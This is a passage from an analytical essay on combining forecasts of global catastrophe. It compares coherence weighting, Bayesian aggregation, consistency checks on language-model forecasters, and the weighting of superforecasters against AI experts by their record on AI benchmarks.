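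They simulated groups of up to 100 people by drawing participants at random and compared coherence weighting with equal weighting. Both methods used repaired answers, so any difference came from the weights. In the best cases, coherence weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% for the facts and 38.0% for the turtle puzzles. Most of the improvement came with the first ten people.

The measured gain on the facts may partly reflect the scoring, because strong weighting often selected students who were both coherent and certain. Collins and colleagues scored each forecast by its absolute difference from the truth, which favors overconfidence when an event either happens or doesn't. Someone who correctly believes that a catastrophe has a 5% chance would expect a smaller absolute error if she answered zero. The turtle puzzles don't have this problem because their true answers were probabilities.

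Weighting helped less when the related statements came one after another, because students could then make their answers add up even if they didn't know who first walked on the moon. When the statements were far apart, students who were guessing tended to contradict themselves, while those who knew the answer stayed coherent because they gave Armstrong 100% and Aldrin 0% whenever the question came up.

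This is another reason to ask about each horizon on a separate page. If forecasters revise their answers afterwards, the weights should still come from the first answers. Otherwise, the weights will mostly reflect who noticed that the numbers had to add up.

Some people give coherent answers without knowing much about the question. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but inaccurate. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and with a β of 100, accuracy fell slightly as groups grew from 25 to 100. Similarly, in the general-knowledge experiments, someone with no idea whether Armstrong was first could say 50% for both "he was" and "he was not", so leaving that pair out of the score made the weights more useful.

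In a catastrophe survey, the equivalent is answering zero to everything. The analyst could leave out all-zero answers when calculating weights, but should keep them in the forecast unless there is evidence that the respondent wasn't trying.

Collins and colleagues also tested whether a person's coherence on some questions predicted their accuracy on others. For the general-knowledge topics, it barely did. Weights based on coherence on other topics improved accuracy slightly and inconsistently when the related statements appeared far apart, and hardly at all when they appeared together. These weights worked better in the turtle experiments, where every puzzle needed the same reasoning.

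Catastrophe forecasts seem to fall between the two. Combining the risks of several periods takes the same arithmetic for every danger, so forecasters who are coherent about nuclear war should tend to be coherent about pandemics. But judging the size of each risk is harder, and forecasters who are good at the arithmetic may not be much better at it. Nobody knows the chance of a pandemic in 2070 the way some students knew about Armstrong.

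If an analyst scores each danger separately, a forecaster may have a high weight for nuclear war and a low one for AI. The group's forecasts for the separate causes may then no longer be consistent with its forecast for the total. Giving each person one overall weight avoids this, but it assumes that coherence in one subject is informative about another.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

None of these experiments used long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues studied the long-range forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about new nuclear powers and changing borders. They didn't test coherence weighting, but they compared the simple average with a method called the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator.

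This method starts from the base rate, which is how often such events happen, and looks at how far each forecaster moves away from it. If the forecasters seem to have different evidence, the method combines that evidence into a forecast that can be more extreme than the average forecast. This is much like extremizing from a sensible starting point instead of from 50%.

With enough forecasters, the aggregator was the most accurate method for 5-year and 10-year forecasts, but the simple average was slightly better for 25-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people have different specialised knowledge about the next decade, while their disagreements about later years are mostly noise, which averaging removes. Combining forecasts by either method helped most at 25 years.

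The comparison gave the aggregator an advantage, because its starting base rates were the actual frequencies of the events in the study. No forecaster could have known in 1997 that 23% of the listed borders would change by 2022. Even so, the aggregator didn't beat the simple average at the longest horizon. For catastrophes that have never happened, an analyst would have to guess the base rate, and the guess could easily matter more than the forecasters' answers. Since the aggregator isn't a simple weighted mean, its forecasts for separate periods may also not add up to its forecast for the whole period.

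### Language models

Researchers can ask language models thousands of linked questions, so they can measure which contradictions best predict inaccuracy. Paleka and colleagues did this with eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that resolved within a few months. The table below gives correlations across models between breaking a rule and a worse Brier score. Each range covers two ways of measuring the contradictions.

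| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of one event times the chance of a second, given the first, equals the chance of both | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| The chance of either event equals the chance of the first plus the chance of the second without the first | 0.20 to 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| An event is no more likely than another that must follow from it | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
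| A question and its paraphrase get the same answer | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |

The first three rules apply directly to time horizons. The conditional rule, which had the strongest correlations overall, applies to questions about a later period that assume no catastrophe has happened before it. The rule for either event covers interval questions, and the rule about what must follow covers cumulative ones. If the pattern holds for catastrophes, a survey with only cumulative questions leaves out the most informative checks.

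Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of these correlations. But forecasting accuracy correlated less strongly with the models' error rates on a general exam (0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions). Consistency on the conditional rule therefore seems to reflect something about forecasting beyond general ability. However, these results come from only a few models, and today's are much stronger.

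Paleka and colleagues found that repair didn't reliably make forecasts more accurate, but they tested it only with GPT-4o mini and three kinds of rule: negation, paraphrase, and a rule about averaging conditional forecasts. They point out that a model could satisfy all three by answering 50% to everything. Their result is a good reason not to treat consistency as a goal in itself, but it doesn't show that repairing forecasts across several horizons would also fail to improve accuracy.

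Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, define coherence differently, as agreement between a person's forecast and her reasons. Forecasters vote on arguments for and against an event, and a formula turns the votes into a score. The forecast must be above a reference probability if the score favours the event, and below it if the score counts against the event. The method drops forecasts that fail this test.

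A test of the filter with 169 visitors to a London festival in June 2024 compared the results with betting odds or Metaculus forecasts, not with actual outcomes. When the filter used those same figures as its reference probability, it moved all three group averages closer to them. The average for whether England would win the European football championship moved from 38% to 35%, against odds of 20%. The average for a question about Nvidia's profits moved from 60% to 77%, against a Metaculus forecast of 80%, but only 6 of 38 people remained after filtering. With a reference of 50%, the England average moved slightly further from the odds, to 39%. These results are weak evidence about accuracy because the groups were small and the test depended too heavily on the figures it was trying to match.

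The experiment with language models did check forecasts against outcomes. Four models judged 2,923 possible answers to 595 questions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Without filtering, the models were right on 69% to 77% of the answers. When each model produced one argument for and one against, they were right on 78% to 82% of the forecasts that passed the test. With more arguments, the gains were smaller, at zero to four percentage points.

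These percentages compare different sets of forecasts, because the filter with one argument on each side discarded 41% to 56% of them. The filter didn't improve the forecasts it kept, which may have been about easier questions. If each question had only one right answer, a model that answered "no" to every possible answer would have been right 80% of the time. The filter may help identify which forecasts to trust, but it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast for every question.

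Using it on catastrophes would also require a reference probability. A 3% forecast from someone who finds the arguments for danger convincing is coherent if the reference is 1% and incoherent if it is 5%. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagree about AI by more than the gap between those two references.

### Weighting by other kinds of skill

Analysts could instead give more weight to people who are good at predicting what others will forecast, a skill the XPT rewarded on its long-range questions. Including only the 16 superforecasters who did this best would lower the group's median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.38% to 0.088%. This weighting would be reasonable if the same ability helps people predict both other forecasters and the world. But someone can also score well because she knows her colleagues' opinions, which doesn't help her predict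 events if those opinions are wrong.

Accuracy on questions that have already resolved seems a better basis for weighting. On the 38 XPT questions resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median forecasts beat most individuals by about one standard deviation.

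Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the long-term risks, so weighting everyone by overall accuracy would change the XPT's catastrophe forecasts very little.

Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on AI questions alone would change the group forecasts more. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI's actual progress on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. The largest relative difference was on whether AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% probability and experts gave it 8.6%, or 3.7 times as much. On climate technology, the superforecasters' medians were closer to the outcomes. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, while the actual price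 was $7.50.

We can estimate how far such results might move a forecast by treating the two groups as rival theories and weighting each by the probability it gave to what happened. The Olympiad result alone gives the experts 3.7 times the superforecasters' weight. Multiplying the ratios for all four benchmarks raises this to about 65 times, which is surely too much because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

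| Weighting | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Only the 16 superforecasters best at predicting others | 0.088% |
| Superforecasters and AI experts equally | 1.7% |
| By the Olympiad result | 2.4% |
| By all four AI benchmarks, as if independent | 3.0% |

The highest forecast in the table is 34 times the lowest, and most coherence repairs would change a forecast by much less than that. The experts' success in forecasting AI benchmarks is some evidence that they understand how fast AI is improving. It is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will kill everyone, because someone who predicts the pace of AI progress correctly can still misjudge the danger.

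### What catastrophe questions can reveal

None of these studies tested coherence weighting on a global catastrophe. Their forecasts covered stocks, sport, an election, general knowledge, turtles and borders, and many of the events were fairly likely. Karger and colleagues describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". More XPT questions, including some about AI progress and nuclear weapons, will resolve in 2030 and may show which forecasters are accurate over eight years.

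The catastrophe questions will probably provide very little evidence about which group is more accurate. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the AI experts gave 0.35%. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.99% chance and the experts 99.65%, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0034. It would take almost 400 independent results like this one to offset the experts' advantage from the single Olympiad question.
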